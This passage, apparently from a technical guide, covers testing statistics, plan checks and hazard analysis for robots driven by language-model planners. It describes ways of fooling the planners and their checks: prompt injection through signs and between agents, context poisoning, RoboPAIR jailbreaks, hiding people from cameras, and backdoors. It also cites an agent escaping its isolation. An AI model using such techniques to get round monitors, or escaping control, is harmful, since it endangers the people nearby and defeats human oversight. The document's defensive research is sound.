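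The same formula shows how little a clean test proves. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any rate for which that chance is below 5%, so the highest rate that remains possible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. That would take 35 days for the planner alone at one trial a second, and almost six years for a physical robot at one trial a minute. If the provider updates the model in the meantime, the tester has to start again.

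By this measure, a hundred runs without a failure support only a failure rate below about 3% for the constrained planner on that mix of tasks, and the ten runs of any single task support only a rate below about 26%. Across all 134 tasks, its failure rate was 0.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% with GPT-4o. Byrd and colleagues also tested it on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, where it completed all ten tasks and the free planner completed five. They give one result per task, so the ten successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

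### Attackers choose their inputs

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble normal use. Three hundred trials with one crate under the same lights mostly test a single situation. A planner that fails whenever two similar crates stand side by side could pass every trial, then fail repeatedly once someone arranges the crates that way.

An attacker looks for inputs that rarely occur in normal use. A planner that fails on only one ordinary instruction in a million could still fail on most attempts with one carefully chosen sentence. In Burbano and colleagues' tests with the robot car, for example, GPT-4o rarely chose to drive on when there was no sign, but nearly always did when there was one.

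The attacker can also try again. An attack that works on 10% of independent attempts has a 90% chance of working at least once in 22 attempts, and the attacker can change the wording after each failure. If the same model is available to the public, the attacker can do much of this before going near the robot.

If the planner always produced the same plan from the same prompt, an attacker could no longer succeed by repeating an input that had failed. But an input that worked on an identical copy of the planner would also work on the robot the first time, provided the rest of the prompt matched.

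### Scoring a threat and testing a repair

Security teams often rank threats by likelihood and impact. The Go2's shared encryption key is easy to score because it works every time. A threat that acts through the planner is harder to score, because its likelihood depends on three things that a label such as "unlikely" doesn't show: how often someone tries, how often an attempt works, and how many attempts the attacker can make before anyone notices.

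It is better to record the measured rate with the number of trials and the model version. Three unsafe plans in 300 trials give a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The team also needs separate figures for accidents in ordinary use and for the most effective attack it knows of.

Unsafe plans also become more frequent as the number of robots grows. If each robot receives 200 instructions a day and one plan in a million is unsafe, a single robot would produce an unsafe plan about once every 14 years, and a fleet of 100 would produce one about every 50 days.

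Testing a repair to the planner takes more runs than testing one to conventional software, where rerunning the attack once is often enough. Suppose an attack on the planner worked 10% of the time, and after an engineer adds a rule to the prompt, it fails ten times in a row. Even if the rule did nothing, there was a 35% chance of that result. The engineer needs 29 failed attacks in a row to bring this chance below 5%, or 299 if the attack originally worked 1% of the time.

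The test should also include reworded versions of the attack. A speed limit in the controller does not need the same repeated trials, because an engineer can check from its code that it applies to every plan.

### Reconstructing an incident

After an accident, an investigator may rerun the planner with the same instruction. A harmless plan would not rule out the planner as the cause. If the planner returns the dangerous plan on 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 reruns will all produce harmless plans.

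An exact replay requires far more than the instruction. Hydari and Iqbal list the model's weights, its full input, the method and settings for choosing tokens, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. The output is repeatable if all of these are fixed, but the robot's maker cannot reproduce the numerical environment of a rented server, and the provider may have retired the model before the investigation begins.

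Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that an investigator needs to know the process's starting state, what happened during the run, which checks the result passed, and what state it led to, but does not need to reproduce the output token by token. They would also record the prompt, the model version, the settings, and the model's available tools and permissions.

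For the crate robot, this means saving the plan when the planner returns it. Logging only the operator's words and the camera images is not enough, because the same inputs could have produced another plan. With the saved plan and the robot's recorded state, engineers can at least replay the conventional software that turned the plan into commands. The ground robot's design lacks reliable logs, so none of this is possible there.

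### Remove the variation or contain it

Thinking Machines Lab calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress", and its software removes variation between identical runs by fixing the order of additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that slows the model by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% in the lab's own post. The SGLang version also accepts a seed with each request, so identical requests can produce identical answers even above temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in principle but acknowledges that engineers can remove many causes of variation, with trade-offs.

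This helps during development, because an engineer who sees one bad plan in 10,000 runs can reproduce it and study it. On a working robot, the slower planner widens the execution gap, and the method requires control of the server. The planner also remains sensitive to wording, and its plans can still be wrong, in which case it will repeat the same wrong plan every time it gets that instruction.

Mandl and colleagues would let the model's output vary and control which results can take effect. Before a run, the engineers decide which properties of a result matter. If π(y) stands for those properties of a result y, two results count as equivalent when

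π(y) = π(y′)

The engineers also set the conditions a result must meet, and the model cannot change them. In the main example, an AI program adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment system. One version passes every test. Another works but fails because it uses an unapproved software library. A third also passes because it has the same relevant properties as the first, although its code is different. For the crate robot, the relevant properties might be the crate, the bay, the speed and the areas the robot enters, while the route within the permitted aisles could vary.

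This approach suits a working robot better, because its movements affect people in the warehouse and the wording of its plans does not. The repeated runs offer some support, since the constrained planner succeeded every time with the two GPT models, although its number of steps varied. Mandl and colleagues have not tested their own proposal, but they cite measurements on AI agents in regulated tasks, where most configurations became fully reproducible once software checked the format of each plan before the agent used a tool.

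The approach also depends on choosing the right properties. The failed plans in the *SHRIMP* study could contain the same steps as successful ones in a different order, so a check that ignored order would have treated them as equivalent. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot protect a property that the engineers left out. If a second language model does the checking, its verdict may also vary from run to run.

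Physical effects leave less room for variation than software does, because a robot cannot undo a collision the way a program can discard a rejected draft. For irreversible effects, Mandl and colleagues recommend a strict check beforehand if the result is easy to check. If it is hard to check, they recommend either requiring human approval or not using a language model at that point.

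## Checks between the plan and the motors

Any planner may return an unsafe plan by chance, and researchers have repeatedly prompted planners to produce harmful ones. Several research groups therefore give the authority to move the robot to a small separate program, called a plan check, instead of the planner.

Operating systems have long used a separate component, known as a reference monitor, to permit or refuse an application's requests, such as a request to open a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the same principle to foundation models that operate software. The monitor has to examine every request, the model must have no way to alter or bypass the monitor, and the trusted part of the system should be small so that attackers have few openings. The monitor doesn't need to determine whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or a backdoor.

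Robotics engineers have similar methods. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes runtime shielding, in which a filter intercepts each command and changes it only as much as safety requires. In runtime assurance, a verified controller takes over from a more capable but unverified one when safety is at risk. A check on a language planner may also have to confirm that the robot is carrying the right crate.

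### Four agents and one arm

In *When Agents Control Robots*, Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea (2026) designed such a check for Cobot-Claw, a working system in which an operator types ordinary-language instructions to a UR3e industrial robot arm. The system has four agents, each built on a foundation model. The orchestrator receives the instruction and delegates parts of it. The vision agent interprets data from a 3D camera, the configuration agent manages settings, and the robotic agent moves the arm and gripper by calling software tools.

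Dividing work among agents also helps attackers. A hostile message may first reach an agent that cannot move anything, which then passes it to one that can. The possible damage depends on the most powerful agent along the chain, so an analyst has to trace each entry point to that agent.

Ranathunga and colleagues identify five classes of attack. They do not use STRIDE, but four of the five fit its categories:

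| Attack class | What happens | Closest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perception injection | Someone moves or hides objects or markers, and the vision agent describes a false scene | Spoofing |
| Cross-agent prompt propagation | A hostile instruction passes between agents until it reaches one that can move the arm | Elevation of privilege |
| Context poisoning | Someone plants false information in a prompt, a stored memory or a reference document | Tampering |
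| Tool scope escalation | An agent gains permissions beyond its task, for example by creating a sub-agent with wider ones | Elevation of privilege |
| Physical actuation sequence abuse | Several permitted movements combine into a collision or take the arm out of its workspace | No clear fit |

A check that examines one command at a time will miss the last class, because every command in the sequence is individually permitted.

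### Permissions that depend on physical impact

The check follows a "zero trust" policy, so it verifies every request, even one from the system's own agents. Its 25 types of rule fall into five groups, which cover who is acting and on whose behalf, what information enters an agent's reasoning, which tools the agent may use, how far agents trust each other, and whether an agent's behaviour changes over time. The rules apply at five points, from the operator's keyboard to the last step before the arm's controller.

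Ordinary access rules depend on who is asking and for what. Ranathunga and colleagues add the physical consequences, which they grade in five "physical impact tiers":

| Tier | Possible physical effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Permit and log |
| 1 | Fully reversible | Permit and log |
| 2 | Reversible with effort, with minor risk | Permit if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise ask a person |
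| 3 | Damage to equipment or minor injury | Ask a person, and refuse if nobody answers |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Refuse unless the action already has dual authorisation |

Each tool has a basic tier, which the circumstances of a particular call can raise:

tier = max(tier of the tool, tier of the requested values, tier of the surroundings)

Closing the gripper slowly in an empty workspace may be tier 1, while moving the arm near a person may be tier 3. The same command can run immediately when the workspace is empty but need approval when someone is nearby.

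Using the highest tier limits what an attacker can gain by deceiving the camera. A false report that nobody is nearby can't bring the tier below that of the tool or the requested values. But if both are tier 1, hiding a person from the camera is enough to make the arm move without the operator's approval. A designer can give all arm movements a higher basic tier, though the operator will then have to approve many harmless ones. An attacker can also make the camera report a person who isn't there, which leaves the arm waiting for approval.

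### Sixty runs of one movement

To find out whether a check was necessary, Ranathunga and colleagues tested whether the models would slow the arm down on their own. The instruction was to sweep the arm from left to right, with no mention of speed. They ran it in three versions: unchanged, with an added sentence about a fragile glass object below the arm's path, and with one about a person standing half a metre from the base. Each version ran ten times with Gemma 4 and ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 60 runs in total. The table gives average joint speeds in radians per second.

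| Added sentence | Gemma 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fragile object | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Person nearby | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Gemma did not react to the person. Sonnet slowed down for both the glass and the person, but slightly more for the glass. With the person nearby, its average speed varied from 0.15 to 0.30 between runs.

Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that such settings are "model dependent and non-deterministic". "Non-deterministic" applies only to Sonnet, since Gemma's speeds had a standard deviation below 0.001. Gemma's result shows that a planner can be almost perfectly repeatable and still take no account of a person. An attacker would have no caution to overcome in Gemma, and could repeat a command to Sonnet until one run produced a higher speed.

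The speeds were modest. A single joint turning at 0.5 radians per second moves a point half a metre away at 0.25 metres per second. The prompt described the risks in words, so the models did not have to notice anything through a camera, which makes Gemma's failure more striking. But the scores are averages over all the movements in a run, so they could hide one fast movement among several slow ones.

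A speed limit just before the arm's controller would apply to both models on every run, and the test is a good argument for adding one. But the test is not evidence that the 25 types of rule work. Ranathunga and colleagues have not yet built or attacked the software that would enforce the rules, and their claim that the rules cover all five attack classes comes from an analysis of the design.

### General rules, turned into rules for one scene

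*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a working check for robots whose planner calls named skills. RoboGuard starts with general rules, which in the paper's tests were to respect privacy, harm nobody physically and stay away from hazardous areas. A conventional program cannot apply "harm nobody" directly, because what the rule forbids depends on the scene.

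RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model to interpret the rules. This model receives the general rules, a description of the robot's skills, and a map of the objects and regions that the robot has found so far. It never receives the user's instruction, so a hostile user cannot argue with it. It reasons through each general rule and writes specific ones in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. For a room with a person and a doorway, it might write:

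- G ¬goto(person): the robot must never go to the person.
- G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)): if the robot goes to the doorway, it must eventually leave.

G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and ¬ for "not". Conventional software combines these rules, translates the plan into the same language, and checks step by step whether the plan satisfies them. If it does, the plan goes to the robot unchanged. Ravichandran and colleagues say that when a plan fails, RoboGuard departs from the user's wishes as little as possible, but their published algorithm replaces the whole plan with the safety rules.

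The simulated tests used seven harmful goals, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting someone, each worded in ten ways and tried in three environments. RoboPAIR, the strongest attack, uses one language model to keep rewriting a hostile prompt until another model complies with it.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
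| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to its internal rules and map as well | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The 0.1% cannot be exact if each attack had 210 trials, as the paper states, because a single failure would be about 0.5%. The overall reduction is still very large. The planner also completed every safe task, though there were only ten kinds. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful instructions when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. By the formula for trials without a failure, this result is compatible with a true failure rate for RoboGuard of up to about 8%.

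### Where RoboGuard fails

RoboGuard's formal half reliably enforces whatever rules it receives, so its failures come mainly from the half that writes them. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments. Also raising the temperature to 0.5 brought them to 25.7%, though the higher temperature made no difference when the model was allowed to reason. In one example without reasoning, the model left out the rule about the person and banned the doorway entirely.

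RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one trial, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained nobody, so RoboGuard wrote no rule against the collision and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote the rule and blocked the approach. If the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written that rule. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) states that RoboGuard filters plans before the robot carries them out but does not supervise the movement or help the robot recover from a failure.

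Each check takes one call to the second model and about 3,500 to 4,300 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues compare this favourably with the 20,000 to 53,000 tokens needed to prepare an attack. But an attacker has to prepare a working prompt only once, while the robot's owner has to run the check on every plan.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for RoboGuard. A simulated household robot received 300 harmful instructions, disguised by five methods of attack. RoboGuard did not intervene at all in 82% of the attacks. Harm occurred in 23.9% of all attacks, compared with 47.7% without any check. Some of that reduction must have another cause, because RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacks and the rate of harm fell by almost 24 percentage points.

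The rules probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ravichandran and colleagues' robot moved around and inspected things, and three general rules suited it well. The household robot had 17 skills, and its harmful tasks included causing fires, electric shocks and poisoning. A published success rate therefore may not hold for a robot with different skills. Checking also took 7.6 seconds per task, long enough for the scene to change, so even an approved plan needs rechecking when it is released to the motors.

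### Strict checks and useful work

Wang and colleagues tested six checks with the same planner, GPT-4o, and also gave the robot 300 safe instructions. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The table shows their results on the finished plan, with and without the robot's camera image. RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about each action just before the robot performs it.

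| Check | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | None | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 31.2% | 19.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard, plan only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, plan only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

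The RoboSafe check gave by far the best protection but made the robot almost useless. The original paper, *RoboSafe* (2025), had reported a much better balance, with robots using the check completing 89% of safe tasks. Different set-ups may explain part of the gap, but a buyer should test a check on the robot's own work before relying on it.

Refusing is also a poor response to an unclear instruction. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) points out that checks like RoboGuard can only allow or refuse a plan, when the right response may be to ask for more information. The paper's system, SafeGate, includes that third option, as do Cobot-Claw's tiers.

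### A safe trip to the wrong bay

A plan that sends the crate robot to bay 4 instead of bay 3 breaks none of RoboGuard's three rules. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) deals with this kind of error, in which a movement is physically safe but unauthorised.

In one design, software turns the operator's instruction into a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and times. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally. A fixed program then compares each proposed action with the signed mission, while a separate program checks physical safety. The robot moves only if the action passes both checks. A notice reading "deliver to bay 4" may still mislead the planner, but it cannot change the mission.

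Chepuri and Srivastava planted such false instructions in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program refused all 109 resulting actions and, in a separate test, accepted all seven legitimate ones. The trials used no robot or simulator, so they test the program's decisions but not the physical effects. Still, the program's decisions stayed consistent even though the two planners behaved very differently, which is the main advantage of keeping the authority outside the model. The same program would refuse the AgiBot X2's unrequested hug unless the mission allowed hugs.

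In an early run, the program let the robot return to its base, although the robot was supposed to do so only when its battery was low. Nobody had written that condition into the mission, so the program had correctly enforced an incomplete rule. Hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible accidents, is one way to find missing rules.

Violations of rules about sequences of actions are especially easy to miss. *RoboSafe* describes a robot that turns on a stove and then leaves to slice an apple. Neither step is dangerous alone, but together they leave the stove on and unattended. Rival checks scored only about 10% on such tasks.

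### When the check is deceived too

RoboGuard's second model cannot read the user's words, but its map comes from the robot's own cameras. Hiding a person from the cameras therefore misleads both the planner and the check. If the mapping software copies writing from the scene into the map, a sign could carry instructions to the second model. PROTEA's judge also works without the operator's instruction and depends on the scene description in the same way.

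In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard and EMBGuard missed more attacks at the planning stage when they were given the camera image, even though nobody had altered it. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 44% to 66%, and EMBGuard's from 38% to 66%. Both also stopped fewer safe instructions, so the image seems to have made them less likely to block instructions in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that a view of an ordinary kitchen distracts the model from a dangerous plan, but they did not test this.

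Some checks use a model to predict what will happen if the robot acts. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified as safe. People may then trust the robot more than they would without the check.

A check is much harder to deceive if it has its own source of information. For example, a printed sign would not affect a laser scanner wired directly to the safety controller, although an attacker could still try to make the scanner detect obstacles that aren't there. The scanner cannot distinguish one crate from another, so it can replace the camera for only some of the rules.

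### Movement without a readable plan

A vision-language-action model produces nothing that RoboGuard can translate into temporal logic. Ravichandran and colleagues say that such models need their own guardrails. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found limited evidence for safety methods that act while a model is generating movements, and weak formal support for long tasks that involve contact with objects.

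What an engineer can still check is the movement itself: its speed, its force and the space it enters. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives an example with a mobile robot in a warehouse. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × τ + v² ÷ (2a) + margin

where v is its speed, τ is the delay before it brakes and a is its braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks the sensors' view and they can vouch for only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the check should intervene, however confident the model is. It doesn't have to stop the robot. At 1.0 metre per second the stopping distance is 0.76 metres, so slowing down is enough.

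The calculation depends on an accurate figure for clear floor. The head of a company called STATE16, Or, notes that a controller may accept a dangerous speed because it treats an outdated map as correct. He therefore suggests first checking whether the information is reliable enough for the proposed movement.

In their survey of robots controlled by language models, Huang and colleagues describe more elaborate filters that calculate every position the robot could reach if it carried out an action, and reject the action if any of those positions is unsafe. These filters work without a readable plan, but they need a good model of how the robot moves.

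None of these limits depends on a movement's purpose. The robot with the backdoor cut a model hand instead of an apple, and cutting a hand need not take more speed or force. A force limit low enough to protect the hand might also prevent the robot from cutting fruit. For such tasks, the makers have to keep people out of reach or use a planner whose choice of object they can check.

### What the check removes and what it moves

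A check before the motors changes each of the earlier threats differently:

| Threat | Effect of the check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile instruction or a backdoor produces a forbidden movement | Removes it, if a rule covers the movement | Movements that no rule covers |
| The planner chooses the wrong crate or bay | Moves it to the writing of the mission | An error that the operator confirms and signs |
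| A sign or an altered image misleads the planner | Moves it to the check's own sensors | A false scene in which a dangerous movement looks safe |
| An intruder logs in to the robot's computer | None, if the check runs on that computer | Direct commands to the motors |
| Someone stops the robot without good reason | Adds new ways to do so | Forced refusals, floods of requests and unanswered approvals |

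The first row shows the greatest gain, because the robot's makers no longer have to anticipate every hostile sentence. But this gain holds only if an attacker can't reach the motors another way, such as by using the Go2's factory password.

The check and everything it relies on become new targets for an attacker. Someone who steals a signing key can authorise any mission, and someone who can edit the rules does not need to deceive the planner. Chepuri and Srivastava point to two less obvious weaknesses. If the software that translates the planner's output gives two different commands the same name, the check may approve one command and the robot may carry out the other. If the robot's recorded location is room 101 when it is actually in room 103, the check will approve an action in the wrong room.

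Attackers can also target the people who approve actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that users may grant permissions they do not understand and that administrators may set rules too loosely. An operator who has approved a hundred harmless tier 3 movements may not look closely at the next one. The paper also counts the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, citing the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A planner that can run code should therefore not share a computer with its check.

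Most of these threats are familiar. A stolen key allows spoofing, an edited rule is tampering, and a flood of requests is denial of service. A check made of fixed rules gives the same answer to the same input, so an analyst can examine it with classical STRIDE in a way they can't examine the planner. The analyst should draw the check as a process with its own trust boundary, and add its rules, keys and sensors to the diagram. If the check contains a language model, as RoboGuard does, the model belongs outside that boundary, alongside the planner.

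The diagram also has to show what happens when the check fails. AuthGuard-R blocks all ordinary actions if its program crashes or loses its records, but keeps a short list of emergency actions available, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. The controller must never carry out the planner's command just because the check returned no result.

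## Hazard analysis and other alternatives to STRIDE

A plan check enforces only the rules that someone has written, and STRIDE doesn't lead an analyst to all the rules the check needs. None of STRIDE's questions would uncover a hug nobody asked for, or a restart command that arrives after someone has paused the line. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts with unacceptable losses and works backwards to the commands that could cause them.

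### From losses to commands

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that might break. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps. The analyst first lists the losses and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss when surrounding conditions are at their worst. For the crate robot, a loss might be an injured person, and the hazard might be that the robot is moving while someone is within its stopping distance. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the robot must not move while anyone is that close.

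In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which resembles a data flow diagram except that its arrows show commands and feedback. The operator commands the planner, the planner commands the skills, and the cameras provide feedback on the result. The drawing can also include people who never touch the robot, such as the manager who sets delivery targets.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could become unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Training slides from IPA, a Japanese government technology agency, divide an unsafe command into four parts: the controller, whether it gave the command, the command itself, and the context. The context matters because "go to bay 3" is harmless when the bay is empty but dangerous when someone is kneeling in it. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur.

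This table applies the four questions to "take the crate to bay 3". It is an illustration and does not come from a published analysis.

| Question | Unsafe command | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner never orders the delivery, and the crate stays in front of a fire exit | The planner has obeyed a false spoken warning |
| Given wrongly | The planner orders the delivery while someone is working in bay 3 | The scene description leaves the person out |
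| Wrong time or order | The robot sets off before the gripper has closed | The planner has put two steps in the wrong order |
| Wrong duration | The robot keeps pushing after the crate has reached the back wall | The wireless link has dropped, and the wheels continue their last command |

The analyst can find all four without imagining an attacker, although an attacker could cause any of them. The G1's unrequested punch belongs in the second row, and the late conveyor restart belongs in the third.

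To explain an unsafe command, the analyst examines the controller's "process model", its internal picture of whatever it controls. For the crate robot's planner, much of that picture is in the prompt. An old camera image, a misleading sign and a person missing from the map all make the picture wrong. The analyst also has to consider that a planner can give a bad command when the picture is right. For example, Gemma kept the robot arm at the same speed when its prompt mentioned a person half a metre away.

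### Evidence from frontier AI and from robots

Aviation, rail and car companies already use STPA, but its use on the most capable AI models is recent. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examines a scenario in which an AI company lets an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness help with its research. He concentrates on one loss, which is confidential work leaving the company. He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

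Mylius asked the four questions about the commands in the control structure and then traced the causes of four unsafe ones. One technical cause was that a reset could fail unnoticed because nothing confirms that it worked. Other causes were organisational. Staff might delay a shutdown because a project is urgent, and the security team might lack the authority to insist on it. A warehouse could have the same problem if a manager with late deliveries can tell staff to switch off a plan check.

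He concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The demonstration supports little more than that. The safety case he compared it with was only a sketch, not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also worked from a description, so he recommends a trial on a real system. To show the effort involved, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents at the company.

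No one seems to have published an STPA of a robot whose planner is a foundation model. Related work covers robots and AI systems separately. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast screening, and *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) uses it to analyse patients' mistakes with a robot that helps them recover. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) develops a guideline for AI systems from three cases, including an image generator.

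*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines the system closest to the crate robot's planner, because one of that system's controllers is a language model. The system is a software tool for safety analysis and does not control a physical machine. The four questions still exposed hazards that a robot maker would recognise, such as an unlogged call to the model, standing rules that changed between runs, and an altered description that steered the result.

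Language models can also help with the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The model suggested 1,159 hazards for 145 losses, for less than two dollars, and the researchers then merged these hazards into 50. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* (Jalali Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) looked at people and robots taking apart car batteries, and its best set-up scored 92 for the share of hazards it found. Cheap suggestions help a team that has no safety engineer, but someone still has to decide which hazards matter.

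SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, does a smaller hazard analysis for every command. A language model receives the command, the scene, a profile of the person being served and a description of the robot's abilities. It then fills in a 12-cell grid that crosses three levels (task, environment and user) with four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). This can catch a hazard that depends on who is in the room that day, which an analysis of the design could only describe in general terms. However, the analysis now relies on a language model, as the planning does, and may miss the same hazards.

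### What STPA catches and what it misses

The best argument for starting the analysis from losses is that a robot can do harm while everyone behaves properly. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) gives the example of a robot that brings liquid near electrical equipment while carrying out a legitimate task. The six STRIDE categories do not cover this hazard or the X2's hug. An STPA analyst would find it by asking when "bring the water" is the wrong command. Gleirscher and colleagues say that STPA makes it easier to spot such cases, in which every function works and the system meets its requirements but still reaches an unsafe state.

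The method also works well for a planner whose plans vary from run to run, because the analyst only has to show that a bad command is possible. Hong and colleagues treat the language model as an unreliable component, much like the "untrusted advisor" in the analysis of the ground robot.

STPA is much weaker on ordinary intrusions. A control structure shows who is supposed to command the motors, but an intruder with the Go2's factory password can send commands by a path the diagram doesn't include. An analyst might find that path in the fourth step by asking how a false command could reach the robot. But nothing in the method suggests checking whether every unit shares one encryption key, whereas STRIDE explicitly directs the analyst to consider whether someone could pass for the owner's app.

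A hazard analysis can also miss a threat if its list of losses is too narrow. An analysis that lists only injuries and damage will leave out a stolen Wi-Fi password, because the theft causes neither. The method can cover such threats if the list includes other kinds of loss, as in Mylius's analysis, which starts from a loss of confidential information.

### Adding an attacker to the analysis

STPA-Sec, the security version, keeps the same steps but adds security losses and covers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. In the second row of the crate table, the analyst would add that someone might hide the person from the camera, or record a genuine command and replay it.

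Engineers have used STPA-Sec on a gas turbine, a small reconnaissance drone and software updates for cars, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). In the car study, analysts found more hazards with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS, a rival method that follows information through the system. But the paper also reports that STPA-Sec covers only security goals connected with safety and gives analysts little guidance on security itself. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes another variant, STPA-SafeSec, which is meant to fill both gaps.

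*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applied the three methods to a ship. It notes that STPA-Sec has no threat model to suggest new causes, and proposes using the threats that STRIDE finds. This combination would suit a robot because STPA-Sec can identify the few commands that could hurt someone, and STRIDE can then show how an attacker might produce them. A team that started with STRIDE alone would have to judge dozens of threats before knowing which could affect the motors.

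### Safety and security teams working on one robot

Most manufacturers have separate specialists for safety and security, and the two groups define "risk" differently. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that safety engineers define it as the likelihood of a hazard multiplied by its severity. Security engineers consider who poses a threat, what access they have, and the consequences for the business and confidential data as well as people.

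Gleirscher and colleagues favour letting the two groups work separately but meet at agreed points, where they exchange specified information and settle conflicts. Their example is a spot-welding cell. If the operator and the robot need the shared hand-over area at the same time, the robot stops with its power on and resumes when the operator has left. If someone enters the guarded part of the cell, the welding machine switches off and the robot adjusts its speed to the person's distance. These measures rely on sensors, so a security fault that lets someone falsify a reading is also a safety fault.

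Security measures can also cause accidents. An access rule might block data that a safety function needs, or heavy logging might slow a controller. Gleirscher and colleagues also note that engineers rarely consider how a security patch affects safety. The same problem arises whenever a provider updates the planner, so an update is an obvious time for the safety and security teams to meet.

The joint standard IEC TR 63069 recommends setting up a security perimeter and doing the safety analysis inside it. This works for the welding cell, because intruders kept outside the perimeter cannot send it commands. But the crate robot's camera can pick up an attacker's sign while working correctly, so the safety team cannot assume that everything inside the perimeter is harmless.

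There is still little evidence for joint working. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a preliminary analysis and a list of open problems, and in 2020 they knew of no published research specifically on the security of collaborative robots.

### Crates, aisles and batteries as parts of the diagram

Other researchers keep STRIDE and extend it. *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure*, by Elleman, Christian and Hale, presents CPSTRIDE, a version for cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with physical processes. Its diagram shows materials and energy as well as data, and adds two kinds of element: devices, such as pumps and sensors, and the links that carry these flows, such as pipes and radio channels.

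CPSTRIDE keeps STRIDE's six letters but widens their meanings. Spoofing includes counterfeit goods, and tampering includes sabotage. Information disclosure becomes "interception", which also covers the theft of materials or energy. CPSTRIDE also drops the rule that each type of element can suffer only certain threats, so the analyst considers all six for every element.

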